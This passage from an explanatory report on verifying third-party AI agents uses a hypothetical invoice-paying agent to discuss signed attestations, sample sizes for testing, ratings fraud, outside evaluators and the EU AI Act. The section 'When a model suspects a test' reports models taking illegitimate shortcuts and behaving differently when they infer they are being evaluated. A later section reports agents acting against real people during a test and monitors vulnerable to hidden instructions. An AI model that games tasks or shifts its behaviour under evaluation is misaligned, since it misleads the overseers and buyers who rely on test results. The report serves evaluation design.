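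Signatures also can't reveal what a registry leaves out. *Multi-Source Corroboration for AI Agent Discovery* (Chandra, 2026), another individual draft, covers registries that hide a record or give different answers to different people. The draft expires on 28 February 2027.

Suppose a checker queries three registries about Larkfield's agent. One returns the card, another reports that no such agent exists, and the third doesn't respond. Chandra's procedure ignores the failed request, because an outage isn't evidence that the agent is unregistered. It records the disagreement between the other two as "suspected", then changes this to "confirmed" if the disagreement remains after a set waiting period, long enough for a normal update to spread.

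The checker also repeats its requests from different countries or networks. If one registry gives German and American callers different addresses for the agent, the checker reports that registry as inconsistent. If the registry declared in advance that its addresses vary by region, for example to comply with data laws, the checker adds a note to the finding but keeps it on the record. The checker signs and stores a result even when all the registries' answers match, so others can see that it ran the comparison.

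This would catch some attacks that a signature can't, such as a registry hiding Larkfield's agent to favour a competitor. But A2A lets a registry show different cards to different customers, so a registry could send a doctored card to the furniture maker alone, and a checker couldn't easily see it. Agreement between registries also doesn't prove accuracy, because three registries could all have copied the same false description from Larkfield.

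### How a valid signature can mislead

A signed card can become misleading without an attacker. In the simplest case, Larkfield switches to a cheaper model and doesn't update its card. The signature stays valid even though the old test results no longer apply.

A signer may also never have tested the agent. A consultancy that signs the claim "complies with payment rules" might have watched the agent handle a hundred payments, or only read a document that Larkfield sent. The signature looks the same in both cases. An attestation should therefore state its basis: a test, an inspection of the code, a review of documents, or just the developer's word. A dishonest signer could lie about this, but it would be making a specific false statement under its own name.

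Even a careful test may cover a different version of the agent. In version 2.3.1, Larkfield fixed a fault in the accounting tool that let the agent overwrite a supplier's bank details. An attestation for 2.3.0 describes the agent with that fault, so the newer version is probably safer. Version 2.4.0 adds the email tool, so a security test of an earlier version would miss the most important new risk.

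The hardest disagreement is over whose signatures should count. The furniture maker might accept any established audit firm, while the hotel chain's bank insists on one from its own list. Larkfield would then have to pay for two audits or lose a customer. Grogan's design leaves the choice to each reader, Huang's refers to "ecosystem authorities", and Zhang and colleagues' has a central body that decides which registries to trust. Raskar and colleagues combine readers' own lists with authorities for particular industries or regions, and list who should issue credentials as an unresolved question.

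Letting readers choose seems better than a single central list, because a mistake by the central body would affect everyone. It is also more work. A small furniture maker has no practical way to assess twenty audit firms, so it will probably accept whatever list comes with its orchestrator. The company that sells the orchestrator would then be choosing the trusted signers for thousands of customers. (Whether firms that developers pay make good signers is a separate problem.)

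### Tying a record to one version

A version number is only a label, and Larkfield can change the agent without changing the label. A stronger method is to use a digest, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. Changing one character of the file gives a different digest. Larkfield could list the parts of a release and calculate a digest of the list:

```
manifest        = digest of the scaffold code
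                + digest of the instructions to the model
                + digest of the tool definitions
                + exact identifier of the model
release digest  = SHA-256(manifest)
```

Every test result and attestation would include the release digest. An orchestrator could then reject an attestation if its digest differs from the one in the current record. *OpenAgenet / OAN Yellow Paper* (Xu, 2026) specifies a similar rule, under which a registered agent can appear in search results only if its package is intact and its version is current.

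Matching digests show that the audit firm and Larkfield are referring to the same release, but not that Larkfield's server is running it. To show that, the server would need trusted hardware, which measures the software it loads and signs the measurement. Grogan's schema can include this kind of evidence. The orchestrator would compare the hardware's measurement with the digest the audit firm signed.

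The rented model is harder to cover, because it runs on the lab's servers and Larkfield can't calculate a digest of it. The lab would have to promise that a model identifier always refers to the same fixed release, and ideally provide hardware evidence of its own. Few small developers could demand that. The digest also wouldn't cover the furniture maker's settings or the agent's memory, since both change after the release.

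A release digest and a signed promise from the lab would be a good start for most buyers. They would catch honest mistakes, such as an attestation that someone forgot to renew, and those are probably more common than deliberate swaps.

### The invoice agent's record with three signatures

Suppose three parties have signed statements for Larkfield's record by early December:

```json
{
  "agentVersion": "2.3.1",
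  "releaseDigest": "sha256:9f2c...",
  "statements": [
    {
      "signer": "larkfield.example",
      "claim": "The agent card describes this release",
      "basis": "developer's own statement",
      "releaseDigest": "sha256:9f2c...",
      "signedOn": "2026-12-03",
      "expires": "2027-03-03",
      "signature": "..."
    },
    {
      "signer": "northgate-audit.example",
      "claim": "Rejected 48 of 50 forged invoices",
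      "basis": "test by the signer",
      "releaseDigest": "sha256:41ab...",
      "signedOn": "2026-11-24",
      "expires": "2027-02-24",
      "withdrawalList": "https://northgate-audit.example/withdrawn",
      "signature": "..."
    },
    {
      "signer": "example-lab.example",
      "claim": "example-lab-model-4.1-2026-09-14 is one fixed release",
      "basis": "signer's own records",
      "signedOn": "2026-09-14",
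      "expires": "2027-03-31",
      "signature": "..."
    }
  ]
}
```

An orchestrator would check that each signature is valid, that the statement hasn't expired or been withdrawn, that the signer is on the orchestrator's own list of accepted signers, and that the digest matches the current release.

Larkfield's statement passes, which establishes that Larkfield vouches for the card for version 2.3.1. The statement adds no evidence that the card is accurate. It could still be useful after something goes wrong, because Larkfield would find it hard to deny having published a false claim, such as a description of an approval step that didn't exist.

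The audit firm's statement is the best evidence of what the agent can do, but the digest in it is for version 2.3.0, so an automatic check should treat the statement as lapsed. A person in the furniture maker's finance department might reasonably give it some weight, because the only change since that version was the fix to the accounting tool. Even for 2.3.0, the 95% interval for a score of 48 out of 50 is 87% to 99%, so the agent might accept as many as one forged invoice in eight.

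The lab's statement supports only the claim that the lab won't quietly put a different model behind the same name before the end of March. It doesn't show that Larkfield's agent uses that model, or that the model is good at reading invoices.

No statement covers how often version 2.3.1 pays genuine invoices correctly, and Larkfield's own earlier figure has lapsed.

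## Testing an agent against its record

To find out whether version 2.3.1 pays invoices correctly, someone has to give it invoices. Suppose Larkfield goes first. It runs the new version on 200 typed invoices, the agent handles 190 correctly, and Larkfield adds a success rate of 95% to the record. The furniture maker, or an evaluator working for it, could check that claim in several ways:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Cost | How it fails |
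|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning Larkfield's test | The same 200 invoices, answers and settings | A score to compare with 95% | About €36 in running costs | Repeats any bias in Larkfield's choice of invoices |
| Unseen tasks | New invoices with known answers | An independent success rate | About €9 for 52 invoices, plus half a day to prepare them | The invoices are unseen only once |
| Trial tasks | Five or ten invoices with known answers | A pass or fail within an hour | Under €2 | Misses mediocre agents |
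| Monitoring | Logs of real payments | A running count of errors | Staff time every month | The errors are real, and some go unnoticed |
| Ratings | Scores from past customers | An average | Almost nothing | Developers can fake them |

The running costs assume €0.18 an invoice, the median in Larkfield's record.

### Old tasks and new ones

A rerun requires the answer key, the budget, the scoring rule and a practice bank account that works like Larkfield's. If the new score is far below 95%, the record is missing a condition or the claim is wrong. If the scores match, the evaluator knows that Larkfield reported its result honestly, but still doesn't know how the agent would do on other invoices. Larkfield might have picked easy ones, or adjusted the agent's instructions until it passed these 200. Published reruns of agent developers' own tests seem to be rare, so it is hard to say how often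 the scores would match.

Unseen invoices avoid this problem, but they may work for only one test. Larkfield hosts the agent, so its servers receive every invoice the evaluator sends. Larkfield could then tune the agent to those invoices, and the evaluator would need new ones for the next version. The evaluator could instead run the agent on its own computers, but then Larkfield would have to give the evaluator its scaffold.

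An evaluator who tests only the rented model has to build a scaffold for it, and the choice of scaffold can change the score a lot, as it did on ARC-AGI-3. Testing Larkfield's hosted agent through A2A mostly avoids this problem, because the evaluator tests the same scaffold the customer gets. But Pan and colleagues point out that agent rankings also vary with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty, the software environment and the judge, so two competent evaluators could still disagree about which of two invoice agents is better.

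### How many tasks expose an inflated claim

Suppose the agent's true success rate is 85%. The evaluator needs enough invoices to distinguish 85% from 95% despite luck. A common standard is an error rate of 5% and a power of 80%. The evaluator would then reject an accurate claim of 95% only one time in 20, and would catch the 85% agent four times in five. The usual approximation gives the number of invoices, *n*:

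```
n = ( (1.645 × √(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / (0.95 − 0.85) )²
  = ( (0.3585 + 0.3006) / 0.10 )²
  = 43.4, or 44 invoices
```

A sample of 44 invoices is slightly too small, because failures come in whole numbers. An evaluator who rejects the claim at five or more failures will wrongly reject an accurate one about 7% of the time. An exact test needs 52 invoices and rejects the claim at six or more failures.

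Smaller exaggerations are much harder to catch. The test takes about 150 invoices if the true rate is 90%, and about 820 if it is 93%. Comparing two agents also takes more invoices than testing one against a fixed claim, because luck affects both scores. Telling a 95% agent from an 85% one takes about 110 invoices for each.

### Claims about rare harm

The furniture maker also wants to know how often the agent makes a payment that nobody authorised. If this never happens in *n* independent runs, the true rate could still be above zero. The upper limit at 95% confidence is:

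```
upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n
```

After 50 clean runs, the upper limit on the rate of unauthorised payments is 5.8%, which would be 58 payments in a month with 1,000 invoices. Supporting a claim of fewer than 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 clean runs, according to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026). That is nearly 60 times as many invoices as the test of the success rate.

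A test on 52 invoices can measure ordinary failures because they are common enough to count. An agent that succeeds 85% of the time will fail on about eight of the invoices, while one that succeeds 95% of the time will fail on two or three. But an agent that makes an unauthorised payment once in 1,000 runs and one that does so once in 10,000 will probably both make none in 52, so the test can't tell them apart.

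Running the agent 3,000 times would cost only about €540, but preparing 3,000 different invoices at five minutes each would take 250 hours. And a limit of 1 in 1,000 isn't strict, since it would allow the furniture maker one unauthorised payment a month.

Safe agents would often fail this test too. An agent with a true rate of 1 in 2,000 has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 runs without an unauthorised payment. To have an 80% chance of passing, it would need a true rate of about 1 in 13,000. A test that allowed one unauthorised payment would need about 4,700 runs to support the same claim.

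Public safety benchmarks are too small to test claims this strict. The largest one reviewed in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* has 2,100 prompts. StrongREJECT has only 313, so a model that produces something harmful once in 1,000 answers has a 73% chance of a perfect score on it.

The number of clean runs needed also depends on the confidence level. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing control software that learned by trial and error, calculates that about 45 clean runs can support a claim that the failure rate is below 5% at 90% confidence. At 95% confidence, it takes 59. *CORE-RL* also suggests adding runs only while the agent still has a realistic chance of passing, which would save money on bad agents. The evaluator should fix the stopping rule in advance, because someone who keeps testing until the results look good will eventually pass an unsafe agent.

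A record that gives only "0%" is almost useless. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined results at or near zero and found that AI developers count different things. In one result, each unit was a run of the same task. In another, from Anthropic, each unit was a task that the model had 30 attempts to solve. Without a count, 0% could also be a small percentage rounded down.

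### When clean runs don't count

Some runs look clean only because the agent failed too early to do any damage. In *OpenAgentSafety* (2025), a safety test of agents using real tools, about 35% to 49% of tasks ended before the agent reached the risky step, often because it couldn't log in or navigate a website. The test used older models, and newer ones probably get further. If 20 of the 50 clean runs had ended before the payment step, only 30 would count, and the upper limit would rise from 5.8% to 9.5%.

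The formulas also assume independent runs, so 50 runs on each of 60 invoices aren't equivalent to runs on 3,000 different invoices. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that standard statistical guarantees don't apply directly to language-model agents, partly because each step depends on what came before. Evaluators can reduce the problem by clearing the agent's memory between runs and using invoices from many suppliers, though customers will use the agent with its memory on.

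Even a valid upper limit doesn't hold against a fraudster who keeps resending whatever works.

### Trial tasks before the first job

An orchestrator won't run 52 invoices before every new delegation, but it could send five with known answers. This would usually catch an agent that is broken or falsely described. An agent that gets half its invoices right has a 3% chance of passing all five, but one that gets 85% right would pass 44% of the time. Requiring ten correct answers out of ten would reduce that to 20%, but 40% of the time it would also reject an agent that really does get 95% right.

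Trials are awkward for an agent that moves money, and none of the agent card's 14 fields shows whether a practice mode exists. The furniture maker could have the agent pay €1 to another account it owns, but Larkfield might recognise this as a trial. A dishonest developer could also use a better model for each new customer's first few jobs.

Pelto (2026), in *NirvanAI Behavioral Trust Protocol (NBTP)*, proposes a more formal entry trial. A new agent that passes a reasoning challenge gets a trust score of 0.5 out of 1. To earn full trust, it must then pass three more challenges and obtain signed measurements from three independent scanning services. The score falls over time without fresh checks, which is meant to catch a developer who swaps the model while keeping valid credentials.

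The falling score is a good idea because agents can change without notice. The challenge is less useful because it tests general reasoning, not whether the agent can pay an invoice. Pelto describes the score as a risk indicator rather than a verdict. The proposal was an individual internet draft that expired on 6 October 2026.

### When a model suspects a test

Models sometimes recognise tests and change their behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice found that Claude Fable 5.2 took an obvious but illegitimate shortcut in 34% of runs on one artificial task. When the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the figure fell to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

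If other agents react this way, tests will make them look safer than they are. But Hsu and Arnesen of OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026). They compared six models' choices in safety tests with similar choices in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose changed the results a lot, and the true purpose and a false one shifted them in opposite directions.

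These findings conflict less than they seem to. The line that peralice added mentioned agent behaviour, so it revealed the test and also hinted at its purpose. A model's behaviour may depend more on what it infers the evaluator is looking for than on whether it detects the test. For example, an invoice agent might pay a forged invoice if it infers that the test is about speed, but refuse if it infers that the test is about caution.

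*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists several remedies, such as limiting what models learn about evaluations in training. The furniture maker can use only the simplest, which is to make tests resemble real work. An agent could easily recognize a practice account named "sandbox" as a test. It would be better to slip a few forged invoices into the ordinary inbox each month, with bank details for an account the furniture maker controls.

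Buyers also can't assume that monitoring will catch whatever a test misses. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) covers the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release tests of leading models. It reports that many of the properties that make it possible to catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

### Monitoring real payments

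The safest kind of monitoring checks a payment before it goes out. Pan and colleagues recommend sending every action with outside effects through a checkpoint the agent can't disable. For invoices, the checkpoint could block payments to anyone who isn't on the supplier list. A second monitor could look for odd sequences of ordinary steps, such as a change of bank details followed minutes later by a large payment. Pan and colleagues would judge such a system by the serious actions it misses, its false alarms, and how long it takes to detect and contain a problem.

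The second monitor is often a language model. The UK AISI's post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical to use one leading AI agent to review another's actions and written reasoning. If the monitor and the agent run on the same model, a hidden instruction that works on one may also work on the other.

Monitoring is the most practical way to collect thousands of runs. The furniture maker would reach 2,995 runs in three months, but by then the three-month limit in Larkfield's record would have passed, and any update along the way would have restarted the count. Thirty similar customers could reach the same number in three days if they pooled their counts.

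Pooled counts need care:

- **Denominators:** "two wrong payments" isn't a rate unless someone also reports how many payments the agent made.
- **Missed errors:** if customers notice only half of all unauthorised payments, 2,995 apparently clean runs support a limit of 1 in 500, not 1 in 1,000.
- **Clusters:** one supplier's new invoice layout could cause 20 errors in a day. Pan and colleagues found clustering in records of driverless car tests from 2017 to 2019. When they allowed for it, an apparent improvement in Waymo's cars was no longer distinguishable from chance.

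Monitoring can also detect an unannounced change to the agent. Each week the furniture maker could run the same 20 test invoices and investigate if four or more fail. If the agent's success rate stayed at 95%, this check would raise less than one false alarm a year on average. If the rate fell to 70%, the check would catch the drop in the first week 89% of the time, but it would catch a fall to 85% that quickly only 35% of the time.

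For the rarest and most expensive errors, testing and monitoring are both too slow, so the furniture maker still needs the bank's limit.

### Ratings from past customers

Past customers have seen the agent do real work, so their ratings could be useful if genuine. The largest open experiment with such ratings is ERC-8004, a proposed standard for listing and rating agents on blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain jointly. It has separate registries for agents' identities, their ratings and independent checks of their work.

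Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the standard on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026 in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*. They found more than 173,000 registered agents and 155,000 ratings. None of the three blockchains yet had a deployed registry for independent checks, which would be the most useful registry to a buyer.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
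| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The researchers flagged reviewers whose accounts got their first money from the same source. This suggests coordination but doesn't prove fraud, since one platform might have set up accounts for many honest users. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent the kind of payment that customers use to pay agents there, which is harder to explain innocently than shared funding.

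The rules do little to stop fake ratings. An agent's owner can't rate it, but the owner can open a new account and rate it from there. Suppose Larkfield's agent has 20 honest ratings that average 80. The standard sets no practical maximum, so a single rating of 290 would lift the average to 90:

```
(20 × 80 + 290) / 21 = 90
```

If a registry capped ratings at 100, Larkfield would need 20 fake ones, which would cost about five cents on Base. A competitor could lower the score just as easily.

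Honest ratings are hard to combine too, because reviewers use different scales. On Ethereum, ratings labeled "review" mixed scores out of 5 with scores out of 100. Some people on Base used the rating field to record revenue, with values up to nearly 5,000.

Xiong and colleagues recommend fixed scales, medians instead of averages, and proof of a real transaction. Larkfield could get around the proof requirement by paying its own agent from another account and getting the money back. They also suggest that reviewers put down a deposit, which they would lose after a successful dispute. That might be a stronger deterrent, but someone would still have to decide the disputes.

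A buyer can also limit how much depends on a rating. *AgentValve* (2026), which proposes a system for authorising payments to agents, warns that a program that turns a public score directly into a payment decision could put any amount at risk. In its design, creating more fake accounts doesn't increase the amount honest participants are willing to risk on them. The furniture maker could more simply ignore ratings from anyone it doesn't know.

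### Public testing capacity

In July, NIST (2026) launched a testing platform called the AI Technology Evaluation. Outside organisations contribute unpublished data and a task, and developers volunteer models. NIST runs the tests in a closed environment and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. Because the data can't leak into training, it can be reused to compare many models, which addresses the biggest weakness of unseen tasks.

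The platform is still small and doesn't yet test agents. It opened with three tests and results from one model. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* describes the tests as image analysis for quantum science, genomics and public safety. An accountants' association could offer a set of invoices for a test, but NIST is accepting very few new tests in the first phase. NIST's *FAQs* caution against expecting similar results on new data and tasks.

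Other public bodies concentrate on the most advanced models. The UK's AISI studied more than 30 systems over two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But hundreds of companies already publish agent cards, and any of them can release a new version of its agent at any time. Public bodies are therefore more likely to test the model inside Larkfield's agent than the agent itself.

Testing can also cause harm. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident in which agents with internet access acted against real people during a cybersecurity test. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring. By 1 October it had resumed most of its evaluation work. An evaluator testing a payment agent should make sure the practice account can't reach a real bank.

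### The invoice agent's test result

Suppose the furniture maker hires Northgate, the audit firm that tested forged invoices, to check the 95% claim. Northgate collects 52 typed invoices that Larkfield has never seen. The agent pays 45 correctly and stops before the payment step on two of the other seven:

```json
{
  "agentVersion": "2.3.1",
  "releaseDigest": "sha256:9f2c...",
  "claimTested": "95% of typed invoices paid correctly",
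  "unseenTasks": {
    "items": 52,
    "successes": 45,
    "interval95": [0.75, 0.93],
    "rejectClaimAtFailures": 6,
    "claimRejected": true
  },
  "unauthorisedPayments": {
    "runsReachingPayment": 50,
    "events": 0,
    "upperLimit95": 0.058
  },
  "developerHasSeenTasks": "since this test",
  "testedOn": "2026-12-04",
  "evaluator": { "name": "Northgate", "relationship": "third_party" }
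}
```

Seven failures are enough to reject the claim. Northgate's invoices might be harder, so this doesn't prove Larkfield was dishonest. The furniture maker should still plan for Northgate's figure if those invoices look more like its own. At 1,000 invoices a month, Northgate's figure would mean about 135 mistakes instead of the 50 Larkfield's claim implies.

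## Who writes agent records now

The furniture maker has Northgate's test result because it paid for the test. But Larkfield controls the record, and neither A2A nor ARD gives an outsider a way to add a bad result to a developer's file. Unless Larkfield publishes the result of 45 out of 52, the next customer's orchestrator will still read "95%" in the record.

Most agents are in the same position. Developers write nearly all agent cards and tool descriptions, and registries mostly check that the files are formatted correctly. Researchers have written detailed records for a few dozen well-known agents. Since August, outside evaluators have gained better access to two of the largest labs, but they are mainly studying models and the labs' safety work, not products like Larkfield's.

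### What registries check

In September, APIs.io opened a registry that agents can join by themselves. According to *One Missing Field Keeps 53 Agent Cards Out of the Registry*, an agent needs no account or key. It submits the address of its card, and the registry runs its three format checks. If the card fails, the registry rejects it and reports which check failed.

After that, the registry fetches the card again every night. It records any failure and the last time the card worked, and it marks a registration dead after three failures in a row. If a developer withdraws an agent, the registry keeps the entry and marks it as withdrawn. An orchestrator can therefore check in the registry whether Larkfield still serves its card, which the card itself can't show. But a card claiming that its agent pays every invoice perfectly would pass all three checks even if the claim were false.

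APIs.io's earlier graders applied more judgement and marked cards down for problems that its published rules didn't mention, such as an interface address that led to documentation instead of a working agent. As a result, 22 cards were publicly labelled nonconforming even though they passed every stated check. A single program now calculates all the grades, and the graders' observations appear beside them as background. This is fairer to developers, but for an orchestrator that needs to pay an invoice, an address that doesn't reach a working agent matters more than whether `skills` is formatted as a list.

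APIs.io also won't write cards for others, on the grounds that a card has to come from a host the agent's operator controls. Other registry designs check more about identity, such as who owns the domain, but none of those described earlier tests whether an agent does its job.

### The 2025 AI Agent Index

The fullest record by outsiders is the 2025 AI Agent Index, which Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026. It has 45 fields for each of 30 agents, or 1,350 entries. The fields cover the product, the company, technical capabilities, autonomy and control, how the agent behaves towards other systems, and safety. The agents are general-purpose products such as ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code, Perplexity Comet and Microsoft Copilot Studio.

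The researchers started with 95 candidates and kept the 30 agents that met their criteria for agency, impact and practicality. Seven researchers filled in the fields. Each took a group of fields across all 30 agents, so one person could judge every emergency stop by the same standard. At least one other person reviewed each entry, and the team settled 37 discrepancies by discussion. The team then used GPT-5.2 with web search to look for possible mistakes in the entries.

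All the Index's information came from public sources and correspondence with developers. The researchers opened accounts and tried demos where they could, but they ran no benchmarks and didn't probe how the agents behaved. So the researchers are independent of the developers, but their evidence is much less so. If a developer's website wrongly claimed that its agent asked for approval before every payment, the Index would probably repeat the claim.

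The Index handles missing information better than an agent card does. "None found" means the researchers found nothing public, "None" means they confirmed a feature was absent, and "Not applicable" means the field was irrelevant to that agent. On an A2A card, a missing payment limit could mean any of the three. But the Index's entries are short passages, averaging 14 words, so an orchestrator couldn't easily compare them without a language model.

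### What the Index couldn't find

The researchers found nothing for 227 of the Index's 1,350 fields (17%). They found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety fields (56%). If those 135 are all among the 227, safety fields account for 59% of the gaps, though they are only 18% of the Index.

The gaps also depended on the type of agent:

| Type of agent | Agents | Safety fields with no public information |
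|---|---|---|
| Tools for building business agents | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |

Larkfield's agent most resembles the first group, whose developers tend to treat safety as data security and compliance. These platforms also leave many choices to the customer, so their developers can't document all the safeguards.

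Twenty-five of the 30 agents had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no information on testing by third parties. Claude Code was the only agent with something in all eight safety fields. The agents from Moonshot AI and Manus had information in only one each. Staufer and colleagues count four agents with their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (A case study in the same paper counts only two, so the boundary between an agent's system card and a model's may be hard to draw.)

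A field may be empty because the developer skipped the test, because it kept the results private, or because the researchers missed a document, particularly one in a language other than English or Chinese. A buyer who relies on public information is in the same position in each case.

Before publication, the team gave developers four weeks to correct their entries. About 23% responded in some form, and only four of the 30 developers' entries drew substantive comments, which the team incorporated. The developers who didn't respond may have had reasons other than agreement. A company with few safety results to show has little reason to help fill in the fields, and a large company may not have noticed the email.

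The Index also goes out of date quickly. Its cutoff was 31 December 2025, and the labs have replaced their main models several times since. A correction form remains open, but someone has to notice a change and report it.

### The first edition

The first edition covered more agents in less detail. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) documented 67 systems as they stood at the end of 2024, with 33 fields each. Casper, Bailey and colleagues sent each draft to the system's developer and got a 36% response rate. Staufer and colleagues say their own rate was lower because the first edition included academic projects, whose authors replied more often.

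The first edition found the same imbalance between capability and safety. Of the 67 systems, 47 had public documentation and 33 had public code. Only 13 had a public safety policy, five had results from internal safety evaluations and six from external ones.

Half of the agents in the second edition refer to a safety framework, a higher share than in the first, but developers may not have become more open. The second edition selected for widely used products and large companies, which are more likely to publish a framework. This change in selection could explain the whole increase.

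### New access for outside evaluators

The Index could include only what companies had published or chose to share. A few evaluators can now see much more. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and workspace. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

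METR can publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*), but Anthropic can require redactions of some sensitive material.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the review, but it couldn't stop METR from publishing a disagreement, and METR had the right to disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted parts.

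Anthropic has made heavy use of its right to redact. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a companion report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. They took no payment, although Anthropic gave them free use of its models. According to METR, Anthropic then redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

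A committee of the British parliament asked Anthropic to explain the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied in a letter of 4 December that the information was commercially sensitive and could help other AI developers speed up. Anthropic would not give the committee the full report. White wrote, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

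### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would have employee-like access there too. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The access is narrower than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

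The evaluators with the most detailed public terms are these:

| Evaluator | Length of stay | What the company can keep out of the report | What the evaluator can disclose about the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Eleven weeks for the first large assessment | Non-public information | Whether redactions mattered to its findings |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Four months | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion | How redactions affect its conclusions |
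| Transluce, at OpenAI | Six weeks | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms in more detail. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But if an employee tells Apollo something in conversation, Apollo can't publish it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest to it, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as essential to the pilot.

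Transluce is taking no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs, approves the staff who take part, and decides on requests for more access. Transluce controls the wording of its report, subject to the restrictions above. It will give an unredacted version to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body outside the company's management will see the full report.

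METR plans two assessments at OpenAI, one of misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and one of OpenAI's monitoring systems. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for evaluators also include time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. This delay is reasonable for a security flaw, since an attacker could use the report, but it would be harder to justify for an unflattering score.

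Critics point to limits on the evaluators' access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time.

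The terms are still a clear improvement on OpenAI's earlier ones. In 2025 OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that outside testers needed OpenAI's approval to publish results from pre-release testing. They could publish freely only if they tested the released model on their own. The institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) also records that OpenAI had the final say over what went into its system cards.

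None of these agreements would produce a record for Larkfield's agent. The evaluators write reports for people to read, mostly about models in training or the lab's internal safeguards. At best, Larkfield could link to a report on the model it rents.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, regulates AI systems according to their use and has distinct rules for general-purpose models. It has no separate category for agents. Most of its documentation duties fall on providers of "high-risk" systems, and the provider is usually the developer.

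Annex III to the Act lists the main high-risk uses, which include hiring, credit scoring of individuals, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Paying a company's suppliers isn't on the list, so Larkfield would probably have none of the duties below. It would have them if it sold an agent that ranked job applicants:

- **Technical documentation:** under Article 11, the provider writes a file before selling the system and keeps it up to date. Annex IV asks for the system's design, its versions, how the provider tested it, and signed and dated test reports. The file is for authorities, not customers.
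- **Instructions for use:** under Article 13, the provider gives deployers the system's intended purpose, accuracy, known risks, human oversight measures and maintenance needs.
- **Registration:** under Article 49, the provider enters most systems with Annex III uses in an EU database. Annex VIII asks for the provider's contact details, the intended purpose, a short description of how the system works, and any certificate with its expiry date.
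- **Conformity assessment:** under Article 43, the provider shows that the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it.

The database is the closest thing in the Act to a public agent record, because Article 71 calls for its contents to be machine-readable. The instructions fit the furniture maker's needs better because they include accuracy figures, but the Act doesn't require a common format for them, so two providers could report accuracy in ways that software can't compare.

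For most of the uses in Annex III, including hiring, the provider does the conformity assessment itself and signs a declaration. An outside body has to take part for biometric systems if the provider hasn't fully applied the relevant European standards. Some AI inside products such as medical devices also needs an outside assessor under the existing law for those products.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the duties on Annex III systems. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed on an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, that moves the date to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028.

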